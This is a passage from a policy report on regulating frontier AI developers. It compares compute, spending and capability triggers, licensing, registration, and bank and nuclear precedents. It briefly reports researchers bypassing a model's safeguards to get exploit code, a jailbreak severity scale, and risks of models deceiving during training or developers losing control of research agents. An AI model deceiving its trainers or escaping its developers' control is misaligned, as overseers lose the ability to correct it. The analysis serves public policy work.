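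The Fed published its own review that April, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to handle basic risks from rising interest rates and from customers who might all leave together. It also found that supervisors had not understood how serious the bank's weaknesses were and had not made it fix the ones they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review concluded that the 2019 rules and less assertive supervision had made matters worse. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and 17 percent short in February 2023.

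Critics mostly attacked that last conclusion. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 rules as Barr's predecessor, denied that they had caused the failure or that he had told examiners to go easier on banks. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued that the review's own evidence pointed to poor examination. Bowman, then a Fed governor, called for an independent review, objecting that the internal one was hurried and overseen by a single board member. Another objection is that the Fed's stress tests at the time assumed falling interest rates, so an earlier test might not have exposed the bank's main problem.

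The critics are right that stricter rules would not necessarily have saved the bank, since examiners already knew of many of its faults. But the liquidity shortfall is specific evidence that the old rules would have required a change before the run. The delays are also hard to defend. The bank nearly tripled in size in two years, while the test for tougher rules used data from the previous four quarters, and banks then had years to comply.

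Both problems would be worse for AI. An AI developer can grow faster than any bank. A bank below a threshold still has a licence and regular examinations, while an AI developer below the threshold of a new law might have no supervisor.

### Counting users in the EU

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. That is about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission can adjust the threshold if the population changes by 5 percent or more.

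The extra duties apply only to services that the Commission has formally designated, and they start four months after the designation. Platforms must publish their user numbers at least every six months. If a service has at least 45 million users, the Commission consults the company's home country before designating it. If a company withholds its figures, the Commission may use other information. The designation ends if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year. The Commission made its first 19 designations in April 2023.

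The main disputes have been about which users to count. Zalando, an online fashion shop, had about 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million counted, because the law concerns material from outside sellers and most of its sales were of its own goods. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025, ruling that the Commission could count all the users because Zalando could not show which of them had seen outside sellers' offers. The messaging service Telegram reported about 41 million users in 2024, just below the threshold. When a figure is that close, the Commission has to decide whether to trust the company's counting method.

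The Act designates services one at a time. Facebook and Instagram have separate designations although Meta owns both, so a company with two services of 30 million users each would not be covered. But a service with few staff and little revenue can qualify, whereas a test based on spending would miss it.

### Triggers for AI developers

Most triggers for AI oversight start from training compute. The revoked Executive Order 14110 had one trigger for models, set at 10^26 FLOP, and another for data centres, based on their maximum computing capacity. Both were meant as placeholders until the Commerce Department defined better ones, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that only a handful of models on the market exceeded 10^26 FLOP in July 2026.

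California's SB 53 classifies developers by compute and revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning. It counts as a large developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a model above the compute threshold but little revenue therefore has only the lighter duties. From 2027 a state agency must review the definitions every year, though it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

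Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception to the presumption that models above this threshold pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and how many businesses use it. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it gives officials a definite cutoff. Without one, they would have to work out which of many general-purpose models deserve attention.

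Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on spending instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That work must be aimed at building models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at around human level or better. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative, and a law could count spending on compute alone or combine the two tests. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than one based on models, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology. Legislators without technical training could also understand it more easily. Including planned spending would avoid some of the delay in Silicon Valley Bank's case, although a company's plans are harder to verify than its accounts.

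A capability test would instead measure what a model can do. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes starting with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and promptly replacing it with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Thomas also favours moving from compute to capability. A capability test is the only trigger that measures the danger directly, but someone has to run it before anyone knows whether the law applies, and dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law might one day cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, but they advise caution while experts disagree about what those capabilities are and how to detect them.

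Officials could also designate companies case by case. Thomas wants this power for new companies that have clearly organized themselves to avoid the rules. It is the most flexible trigger but the least predictable, because a company cannot work out in advance whether the law will cover it. The EU reduces this uncertainty by publishing criteria and letting companies respond. The US National Security Agency already designates "covered frontier models", but only for voluntary testing.

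Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes binding rules under government supervision, but would let the government agency set the threshold for which companies are covered. If existing members set it, they would have an interest in suiting themselves and could use it to shut out or burden competitors.

### Four invented companies

Four imaginary companies show where the triggers differ. All of them sell general-purpose models in California and the EU.

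- **Large developer:** It spends $8 billion a year on AI research and has $5 billion in revenue. Its best model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has dangerous capabilities.
- **Start-up:** It spends $60 million and has almost no revenue. Its model took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP but can give serious help with cyberattacks.
- **Big spender:** It spends $2 billion on many medium-sized models and has $3 billion in revenue. Its largest model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and none has shown dangerous capabilities.
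- **Split group:** It has two wholly owned subsidiaries, each with $600 million in AI research spending and $300 million in revenue. One of them has trained a dangerous model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Trigger | Large developer | Start-up | Big spender | Split group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Covers the subsidiary that trained the model |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue (SB 53, large developers) | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Covers the same subsidiary, because affiliates' revenue counts |
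| 10^25 FLOP presumption (EU) | Covered | Escapes unless the Commission designates its model | Covered | Covers the subsidiary that provides the model |
| $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Escapes | Covered | Escapes unless the law adds the subsidiaries together |
| Capability test | Covered | Covered if someone tests the model | Escapes | Covers the subsidiary with the dangerous model |
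| Case-by-case designation | Officials decide | Officials decide, if they know about it | Officials decide | Officials decide |

The start-up falls below every numerical threshold. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover it would also cover a great many harmless companies. Only a capability test or a designation can single it out, and both depend on someone noticing the model.

Whether the law should cover the high-spending company depends on the law's purpose. If the only worry is that a released model could help an attacker, there is little reason to cover the company yet. But it may hold valuable training secrets, and it could train a much larger model within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern about theft, sabotage and weak internal controls is a reason to cover it.

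A law could combine triggers, such as by covering any company that passes either 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in spending. That would cover three of the four companies even without counting the subsidiaries together. Requiring both would cover only the large developer, unless the law combined the split group's spending. Toner and Fist describe two other ways of combining tests. A law could start with a very high compute threshold and use other criteria to add companies, or it could cover many companies and let the safer ones earn an exemption. US copyright law takes the second approach with online services, which can avoid liability for their users' infringements if they follow set procedures such as removing material after a complaint.

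To cover start-ups, regulators could require capability tests above a low compute threshold and reserve the heavier duties for companies whose models prove dangerous. Many more companies would then have to run tests, and some capable small models would still fall below the threshold.

### Companies that split themselves up

The split group escapes the spending trigger only if the law treats each subsidiary as a separate company. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to try splitting up this way, and point to areas of US law that already deal with the tactic. Courts sometimes hold a company's owners responsible when the company is a sham, which is known as "piercing the corporate veil". In bankruptcy they can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and in labour law they can treat companies with shared ownership, management and operations as a single employer.

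Banking law has the most direct solution. A US company generally controls a bank if it owns at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares, can choose most of its directors, or otherwise has a controlling influence over it. Under a similar test for AI, one parent would control both subsidiaries, so their spending would be combined and the group would be covered at $1.2 billion. SB 53 already combines revenue this way, because it counts companies under common control as affiliates.

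Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be easy to spot, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. Their argument is persuasive for wholly owned subsidiaries, but partial ownership is harder to assess. If a cloud computing company held 30 percent of a developer's voting shares, the two would count as one group under the 25 percent test, and all of the cloud company's own AI research might count too. If it held no shares but supplied the developer's money, chips and customers under a contract, it would not count as controlling the developer under a test based only on shareholdings, however much the developer depended on it. The "controlling influence" part of the banking test is meant for such cases, but it requires officials to examine each relationship.

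Splitting into smaller companies is less useful for avoiding a compute threshold, because the FLOP are counted for each model. A developer would have to divide the training, perhaps by having one company train a model to just below the threshold and another finish it. The law could address this by counting all the compute that went into a model, no matter which company paid for it.

### Small and late-coming developers

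A more basic difficulty is whether to cover developers that are small or reach the frontier late. A high spending threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance and lets officials concentrate on a few companies, which Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as an advantage. Thomas would rather include start-ups that train frontier models, because they would then have a say in the rules, and compliance would cost little compared with their computing bills. These positions differ less than they seem to, since a start-up that can pay for 10^26 FLOP is already a large business by ordinary standards.

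The harder case is a company that can reach the frontier without much money or compute. Caputo argued in early 2025 that this could become common. Developers were reportedly getting smaller gains from larger initial training runs, partly because good training text was running short, and were turning to other methods such as longer reasoning. If those methods replaced scale, many more companies might reach the frontier. Regulators would then lose the short list of familiar leading developers that they had taken for granted.

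The bank score is little help in deciding which AI companies to cover. It works for banks because a bank's size and connections limit how much harm its failure can do, so the small banks it leaves out are unlikely to bring down the world economy. An AI company's small size does not limit the harm if its model can help someone build a biological weapon.

Ball and Ramakrishnan partly concede the point. They say regulating the leading companies might no longer be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many people make such weapons. They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced models could bring risks that older ones do not, such as sophisticated deception during training, and could worsen familiar risks by acting with more autonomy.

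Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the risks from behind the frontier. If the danger lay with a manageable number of smaller companies, a second set of entity-based rules could cover them, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Governments could limit who may possess or use powerful models, but this would seriously restrict personal liberty and might not work unless other countries did the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about strengthening the likely targets, and favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This would probably require help from frontier models, which would give governments another reason to oversee the companies that make them.

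## Granting, conditioning and withdrawing permission to operate

Once a law covers a company, the government has to decide what the company must do before it can start or continue its work. The requirements range from the lightest, telling a regulator what it is doing, to the strictest, waiting for approval at every major step. British licences for nuclear operators and banks show how the stricter options work over many years. In the summer of 2026, the US government controlled the release of several AI models without any licensing law.

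### From notification to step-by-step approval

| Level of control | What the company does | What the regulator gains | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells the regulator about an activity and carries on | Knowledge of who is doing what | Paperwork |
| Registration | Enters itself or its product on an official register before doing business | Comparable information about the whole industry, and a register it can strike companies from | Disclosure of commercial secrets, and the risk of suspension |
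| Licence with conditions | Shows that it is fit to operate, then keeps to the conditions | A say in who enters, and power over how they operate | An application that can take years, and continuing compliance |
| Approval of each major step | Stops at set points until the regulator agrees | A chance to prevent a specific danger | Repeated delays, at times the regulator controls |

The levels differ most when the regulator does nothing. A company that only has to notify the regulator can go ahead without a reply, so a slow or understaffed regulator puts the public at risk. If the company needs a licence, it has to wait for a decision, and the delay costs it money.

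Legal labels can also be misleading. The EU AI Act's duty to report a model that crosses the compute threshold is only a notification requirement, while China's similar-sounding filing rule works in practice as an approval.

### Registering frontier models

The best-developed proposal for registration comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, who first made it in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Hadfield (2026), *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that a developer be required to register its most advanced models with a national registry before deploying them in the country. The developer would disclose each model's size, the compute and data used in training, the tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would not have to pass any test or meet any standard but could face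 penalties for fraud or omissions. The government would keep the information confidential, as it does with tax returns.

Hadfield argues that officials cannot regulate AI models without information about them, and most of that information is inside the companies that build them. Leading scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and a registry would let the government collect evidence before taking a side. The 2023 proposal set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, to mark the limit of what officials knew rather than to estimate where the danger began.

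Customers would do much of the enforcement. Employers already have to check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and businesses that buy AI services would similarly have to check that the model was registered. Foreign developers would also need to register to sell to law-abiding businesses. If the government suspended a registration, lawful sales would stop quickly. Software might check a model's registration each time a customer's program called the model.

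Officials with the power to suspend models would do more than keep a list. Hadfield imagines one developer disclosing a dangerous capability that its competitors have not tested for. Suspending the competitors' models might be wise, but officials would then be deciding which risks justify taking a product off the market, as a licensing authority does. They would need legal grounds for the decision, and companies would need a way to challenge it.

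Like the EU rules, the duty to register could miss models that a developer uses only internally. Registering the company and having it report regularly on its internal models would close that gap.

### The UK nuclear site licence

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may build or run a nuclear power station in the UK without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Only a company can hold a licence, and it cannot transfer it to another. The company must also run the site itself. The ONR checks that it employs enough qualified people to understand the plant and judge its contractors' work, because a company that had outsourced all its expertise could not effectively take responsibility for safety.

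The developer of Sizewell C, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, applied for a licence in 2020. By 2022 it had satisfied the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on everything except the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land. These affected whether the licence holder would have enough control over its own site and decisions, not the reactor's design. The ONR granted the licence in May 2024.

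Every UK nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions. Most set a goal and leave the method to the company, which must "make and implement adequate arrangements" for matters such as training, emergencies and maintenance. The word "adequate" gives the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) much of its power, because an operator with weak arrangements is in breach of its licence even if it follows them. Under California's SB 53, an AI developer can comply by following a weak framework.

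Even after granting a licence, the ONR can set hold points, which are stages the company may not pass without the ONR's consent. Examples are starting construction of a reactor building, loading fuel and restarting after a planned shutdown. At each one, the company presents a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe. In 2018, inspectors at Hunterston B in Scotland found more cracks in Reactor 3's graphite core than the safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when the ONR agreed to about six more months of operation. Consent for a limited period lets a regulator respond to uncertainty without closing a plant permanently.

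Another condition requires a licensee to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to assess any reorganisation that could affect safety before carrying it out. The ONR can stop a change it has concerns about. Regulators added this control after a 1998 audit of the Dounreay nuclear site, which found that reorganisation and heavy reliance on contractors had weakened the operator's technical ability. For an AI developer, a similar condition could cover the closure of a safety team or a large cut in security staff.

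A company can surrender its nuclear site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can revoke it, but the company broadly remains responsible for the site until the regulator accepts that the radiation danger has ended. AI would need a similar rule, because a developer that lost its licence would still have its model weights, and someone would have to keep paying to guard them.

Hold points for AI could come before a very large training run, a new model's first internal use and its release. They would be harder to administer than in a power station, because models change faster than reactors and their risks are harder to estimate. The British system is also slow and expensive. A government-commissioned taskforce led by John Fingleton concluded in 2025 that the UK had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and partly blamed complicated and overly cautious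 regulation.

### The bank licence

In the UK the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, licenses banks with the agreement of the Financial Conduct Authority. It examines four things in particular:

- **Owners:** Anyone who wants to hold 10 percent or more of the bank needs approval, and so does anyone who buys a stake that large later.
- **Managers:** The people in the most senior posts must be honest, competent and financially sound.
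- **Business plan:** The bank has to explain how it will make money, what could go wrong and how it could close without disrupting its customers.
- **Capital:** The owners must put in enough of their own money to absorb losses.

The bank must meet the basic conditions for as long as it operates. If it fails to meet them, the regulator can restrict what it does or cancel its permission. The bank gets written reasons and can take the decision to an independent tribunal.

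A new bank can also start with a restricted licence, usually for up to a year, while it finishes hiring staff, raising money and testing its systems. During that time it can typically hold no more than £50,000 in customer deposits in total. Having a licence makes it easier for the bank to attract investors, and the deposit limit means few customers would suffer if it failed. An AI start-up could similarly get permission to train a model and offer it to a small group of testers before it has all the staff and security that a full licence would require.

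Most of these checks would transfer easily to AI. A government would want to know if a hostile state was buying a large stake in a frontier developer. Capital requirements are the hardest to transfer, because banks calculate how much capital they need from long records of losses, which AI developers lack. A regulator could still require an AI developer to hold enough money or insurance to protect its model weights and wind down safely if its revenue collapsed.

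### Whether licensing keeps new companies out

The main argument for licensing AI developers is that regulating them only after a disaster may be too late. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after an airliner collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and reformed banking after the 2008 crisis. Mark and Scher fear society might not get a similar chance to recover from an AI system more capable than people. A licence also gives a regulator leverage that a fine does not, since a rich company can pay a fine and carry on.

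Opponents reply that licensing protects the companies that already have licences. Hadfield, who favours registration, describes how medieval rulers gave guilds the exclusive right to practise a trade, which limited entry and enriched both guild members and rulers. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov et al., 2002), a study of 85 countries, found that countries with heavier procedures for starting a business had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better products. However, the study covered ordinary businesses, whose failures seldom endanger the public.

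Banking is a closer comparison. The number of new US banks fell from more than a hundred a year before the 2008 crisis to almost none afterwards, and many bankers blamed regulation. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), using data from 1976 to 2013. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without any change in the rules, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made new banks unprofitable. Regulation could still account for up to a quarter of the decline.

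Metro Bank opened in 2010 as the UK's first new high-street bank in more than a century. In 2013, regulators made entry easier by reducing the capital a new bank needed at the start and introducing the restricted licence. They authorised more than a dozen new banks over the next five years or so. The recovering economy and the spread of mobile banking also contributed, but the increase suggests that the design of a licence affects how many companies apply.

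For frontier AI developers, the wait for a licence would probably be a bigger barrier than the cost of applying, which would be small beside their computing bills. Revolut, a large financial technology company, applied for a UK bank licence in 2021 and received a restricted one only in July 2024, a delay that would leave an AI model obsolete.

A legal deadline would help, but legislators would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval protects the applicant but could let a dangerous model through when officials are overloaded, while automatic refusal could hold back a safe one. A sensible compromise would be to let low-risk activities go ahead at the deadline and require explicit approval for the few most dangerous ones.

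### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Regulators can impose many sanctions short of withdrawing a licence, such as fining a firm, removing its managers or banning new products. The Federal Reserve's cap on the size of Wells Fargo is one of the harshest that a large bank has received.

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. Regulators other than the Federal Reserve fined the bank $185 million that year. The bank later put the number of potentially unauthorised accounts at about 3.5 million, and admitted charging hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car insurance they might not have needed. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had pursued growth without controlling its risks, and on 2 February 2018 it limited the bank's growth until its management improved.

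Under the order, Wells Fargo could not grow beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it had at the end of 2017. The Federal Reserve measured compliance by a two-quarter average, which allowed short-term swings. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, so existing customers lost little. But to expand in one area it had to give up something in another, and it turned away some large corporate deposits and held back its trading business. From 2017 to the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion in assets, while Wells Fargo shrank slightly.

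To end the cap, the bank had to write plans to improve board oversight and risk control, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out and have an outside party review the results. Its chief executive at first expected to finish within the year, but it took more than seven years. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after the bank had replaced its chief executive and most of its board and rebuilt its risk management system.

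The cap kept the bank's leaders working on the problem for much longer than a fine would have. It was simple to measure, and it cost the bank more the longer the bank delayed. But it did not stop misconduct quickly. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over failures that affected more than 16 million accounts, and some of those failures had continued after 2018. The cap was also too rigid for an emergency, and the Federal Reserve had to relax it in April 2020 so that the bank could lend to small businesses under pandemic relief programmes.

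### What a cap could limit at an AI developer

A growth limit for an AI developer would need a measure as clear as a bank's total assets, and the nearest equivalent is computing power. A regulator could forbid the company to train a model with more compute than its largest existing one until it had met a condition, such as fixing security weaknesses. Customers would keep the products they had, and outsiders could use electricity and chip use to help check compliance. But the company could still make its models more capable through better methods or by letting them reason for longer, so the limit might need to cover total research compute.

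A regulator might instead limit internal use if a developer had lost control of AI agents doing its research. It could bar the developer from giving the agents access to training systems, or require a person to approve their actions. These limits target the danger directly, but outsiders could not detect a breach without access to the company's internal records. The draft SAFE AI Act, which would allow limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, combines elements of both approaches.

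A limit on new customers is the easiest condition to enforce. In 2021 Germany's financial regulator restricted N26, an online bank with weak controls against money laundering, to 50,000 new customers a month, and it kept a limit in place until 2024. For an AI developer, a limit like this would work well against problems that grow with the number of users, such as poor monitoring of misuse, but it would do nothing about the theft of model weights or dangerous internal experiments.

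A cap could also harm an AI developer faster than it harmed Wells Fargo, which survived seven years without growing. An AI developer that could not train a larger model for one year might lose customers and staff to competitors, and it may have promised to pay for data centres it could no longer fully use. Because a cap could destroy the company it was meant to reform, it should have early review dates and exact conditions for its removal.

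### Withdrawing permission from a company others depend on

The threat to revoke a licence is only useful if the company believes it. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, had to stop auditing public companies in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing justice over its work for the energy company Enron. The firm had already collapsed when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Later that year KPMG, another of the five, admitted to a large tax fraud. Only four big firms remained by then, and prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million without seeking a conviction.

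Frontier AI has similarly few suppliers. If hospitals, banks and government agencies rely on one developer's models, shutting that developer down would hurt them immediately, and competitors may lack the computing power to take over. The government may itself be a major customer, and it may fear giving foreign developers an advantage. A developer that knows this can expect regulators to be lenient.

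Bank regulators made the threat of withdrawing permission to operate more credible by preparing for banks to fail. When Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary was failing in March 2023, the Bank of England sold it to HSBC for £1 over a weekend. The owners lost their bank, but customers could use their accounts on Monday. Large banks also have to write plans for their own orderly closure. An AI developer's licence could likewise require a plan for keeping an older, safer model running, moving essential customers to other suppliers and securing the model weights.

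### The US release restrictions of summer 2026

The United States came closest to withdrawing permission from an AI developer in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners to use in defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national from using either version, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

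The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both versions for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not include specific details of the security concern.

The order was a response to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was not a serious danger, because every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks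 more harmless requests than before. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

The US government attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. This resembles a licence with conditions, some of which cover models Anthropic had not yet built.

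In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses milder wording, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and adds that such a process should not become the long-term default. The law firm Steptoe put the number of partners at about 20 organisations, with no public list and no way to apply.

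OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called a green light from the administration. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries.

Dean Ball saw these restrictions as confirmation that the voluntary programme was really a licensing system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that even the administration does not seem to know what a company must do to get approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes the programme as licensing, and argues that the action against Anthropic made later requests hard to refuse. That description fits how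 the companies had to behave, although only Anthropic received a binding order and the June executive order disclaims any mandatory licence.

The administration finished a framework for voluntary testing in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. On the day the executive order was signed, ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) had welcomed the order's voluntary approach but warned that secret benchmarks and official discretion could favour established companies.

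Officials may need to act quickly and keep some details secret. They may have only hours to respond after learning that a model can help attackers, and publishing the exact test could teach people how to pass it dishonestly. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. But it would allow only temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. It worries that a president could otherwise use secret approvals to reward political allies or punish critics.

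None of those protections would require the government to reveal a dangerous technique. Bank regulators also take emergency action on confidential information, but they act under a published law, and the bank can challenge them afterwards. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is clear and based on technical facts. It has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Companies would know what to expect if a scale like this were public, but a regulator should not leave the final version to the companies it regulates.

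The episode is weaker evidence about how much disruption shutting down an AI supplier would cause. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models also kept working. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would be much more disruptive.

### Legal limits in the United States

A proper licensing system would almost certainly need an act of Congress. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the president's existing powers and concludes that they could support only parts of such a system. Export controls are among the more useful of these powers. The rules count showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which helps to explain how an order about foreigners could also cut off Americans' access to a product. But the rules generally do not cover software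 that anyone can freely download, so a developer that publishes its model weights would mostly fall outside them.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is a further obstacle. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get official permission before they speak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unlawful. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the case set no binding precedent.

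Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people produce with it, but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a well-designed approval system for models even if some protection applies. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is less sure that weights are unprotected and would build speech protections into any licence either way.

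The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time and to go to court to keep a film off the screen, and it required the court to rule promptly. The Supreme Court has also struck down permit schemes that let officials refuse for any reason. An AI licence with published criteria, a deadline and quick access to a judge would have a much better chance of surviving in court than the unpublished process of 2026. Conditions about a company's security or staffing would probably be safer still, because they do not depend on what its models say.

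Mark and Scher see administrative procedure as the bigger obstacle to approving models. US agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, collect comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, which may be too slow for AI. Congress could write the basic conditions into the law and let the regulator issue temporary ones that expire on a set date unless the regulator completes the full procedure. Congress could do this in the MONITOR Act, which would already require approval before an advanced model is released.

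## Setting duties for managers and internal organisation

The British nuclear licence requires "adequate arrangements" for safety but leaves the operator to design them. Researchers call this management-based regulation. It requires a firm to find its own risks, choose how to control them and show that the controls work. A government can impose such duties with or without a licence.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that this approach suits industries where firms differ greatly and harm is hard to measure. Meat processing is one of its examples. US inspectors used to judge meat by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria, and laboratory results may arrive after a plant has to ship its perishable products. Since the late 1990s, each plant has had to list the hazards at every stage of its process, identify the points where it can control them and set a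 limit for each point. It must also monitor those limits and plan what to do if one is breached.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes a similar case for AI. General-purpose models have so many uses and change so quickly that a regulator could hardly write one design rule or performance test for all of them. Coglianese and Crum would instead require developers to document what could go wrong, monitor their systems and perhaps open their records to regulators. They would still allow fixed rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves.

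### Safety management systems in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that governments put into national law. Its Annex 19, which has applied since 2013, requires airlines, airports, aircraft manufacturers and others to have a safety management system, a set of routines for dealing with hazards before they cause an accident.

The system begins with a safety policy and an accountable executive. Under US rules, this executive must be the person who has final authority over the airline's operations and controls its money and staff, so the airline cannot give the role to a safety manager with no budget. The airline must then identify hazards and control the risks, measure whether its controls work, and train and inform its staff.

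An invented example shows how these parts fit together. Air traffic control moves a flight to a shorter runway just before departure, and the crew almost takes off with engine power calculated for the original one. The first officer reports the mistake. The airline's safety staff search recorded flight data and find 12 similar errors from the past year. In ICAO's guidance, likelihood runs from 1 to 5 and severity from E (negligible) to A (catastrophic). The staff rate this risk 4B, meaning that it occurs occasionally and could have very serious consequences. ICAO's sample table classifies a 4B risk as intolerable.

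The airline therefore has to act, so it tells both pilots to redo the calculation separately after any runway change and compare their answers. The staff expect this to lower the rating to 2B, which the airline may accept if it keeps monitoring the risk. They then count the errors in each month's flight data. If the number does not fall, they look for a stronger control, perhaps a cockpit warning system, and the accountable executive decides whether to pay for it. Pilots study the case in training, and the first officer is told what the airline did about the report. If the airline later replaces the calculation software, it must assess the risks before switching.

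All of this depends on the first officer speaking up. US pilots can send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

### The UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The UK created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime to make that harder. It applied to banks from 2016 and later to insurers and most other financial firms.

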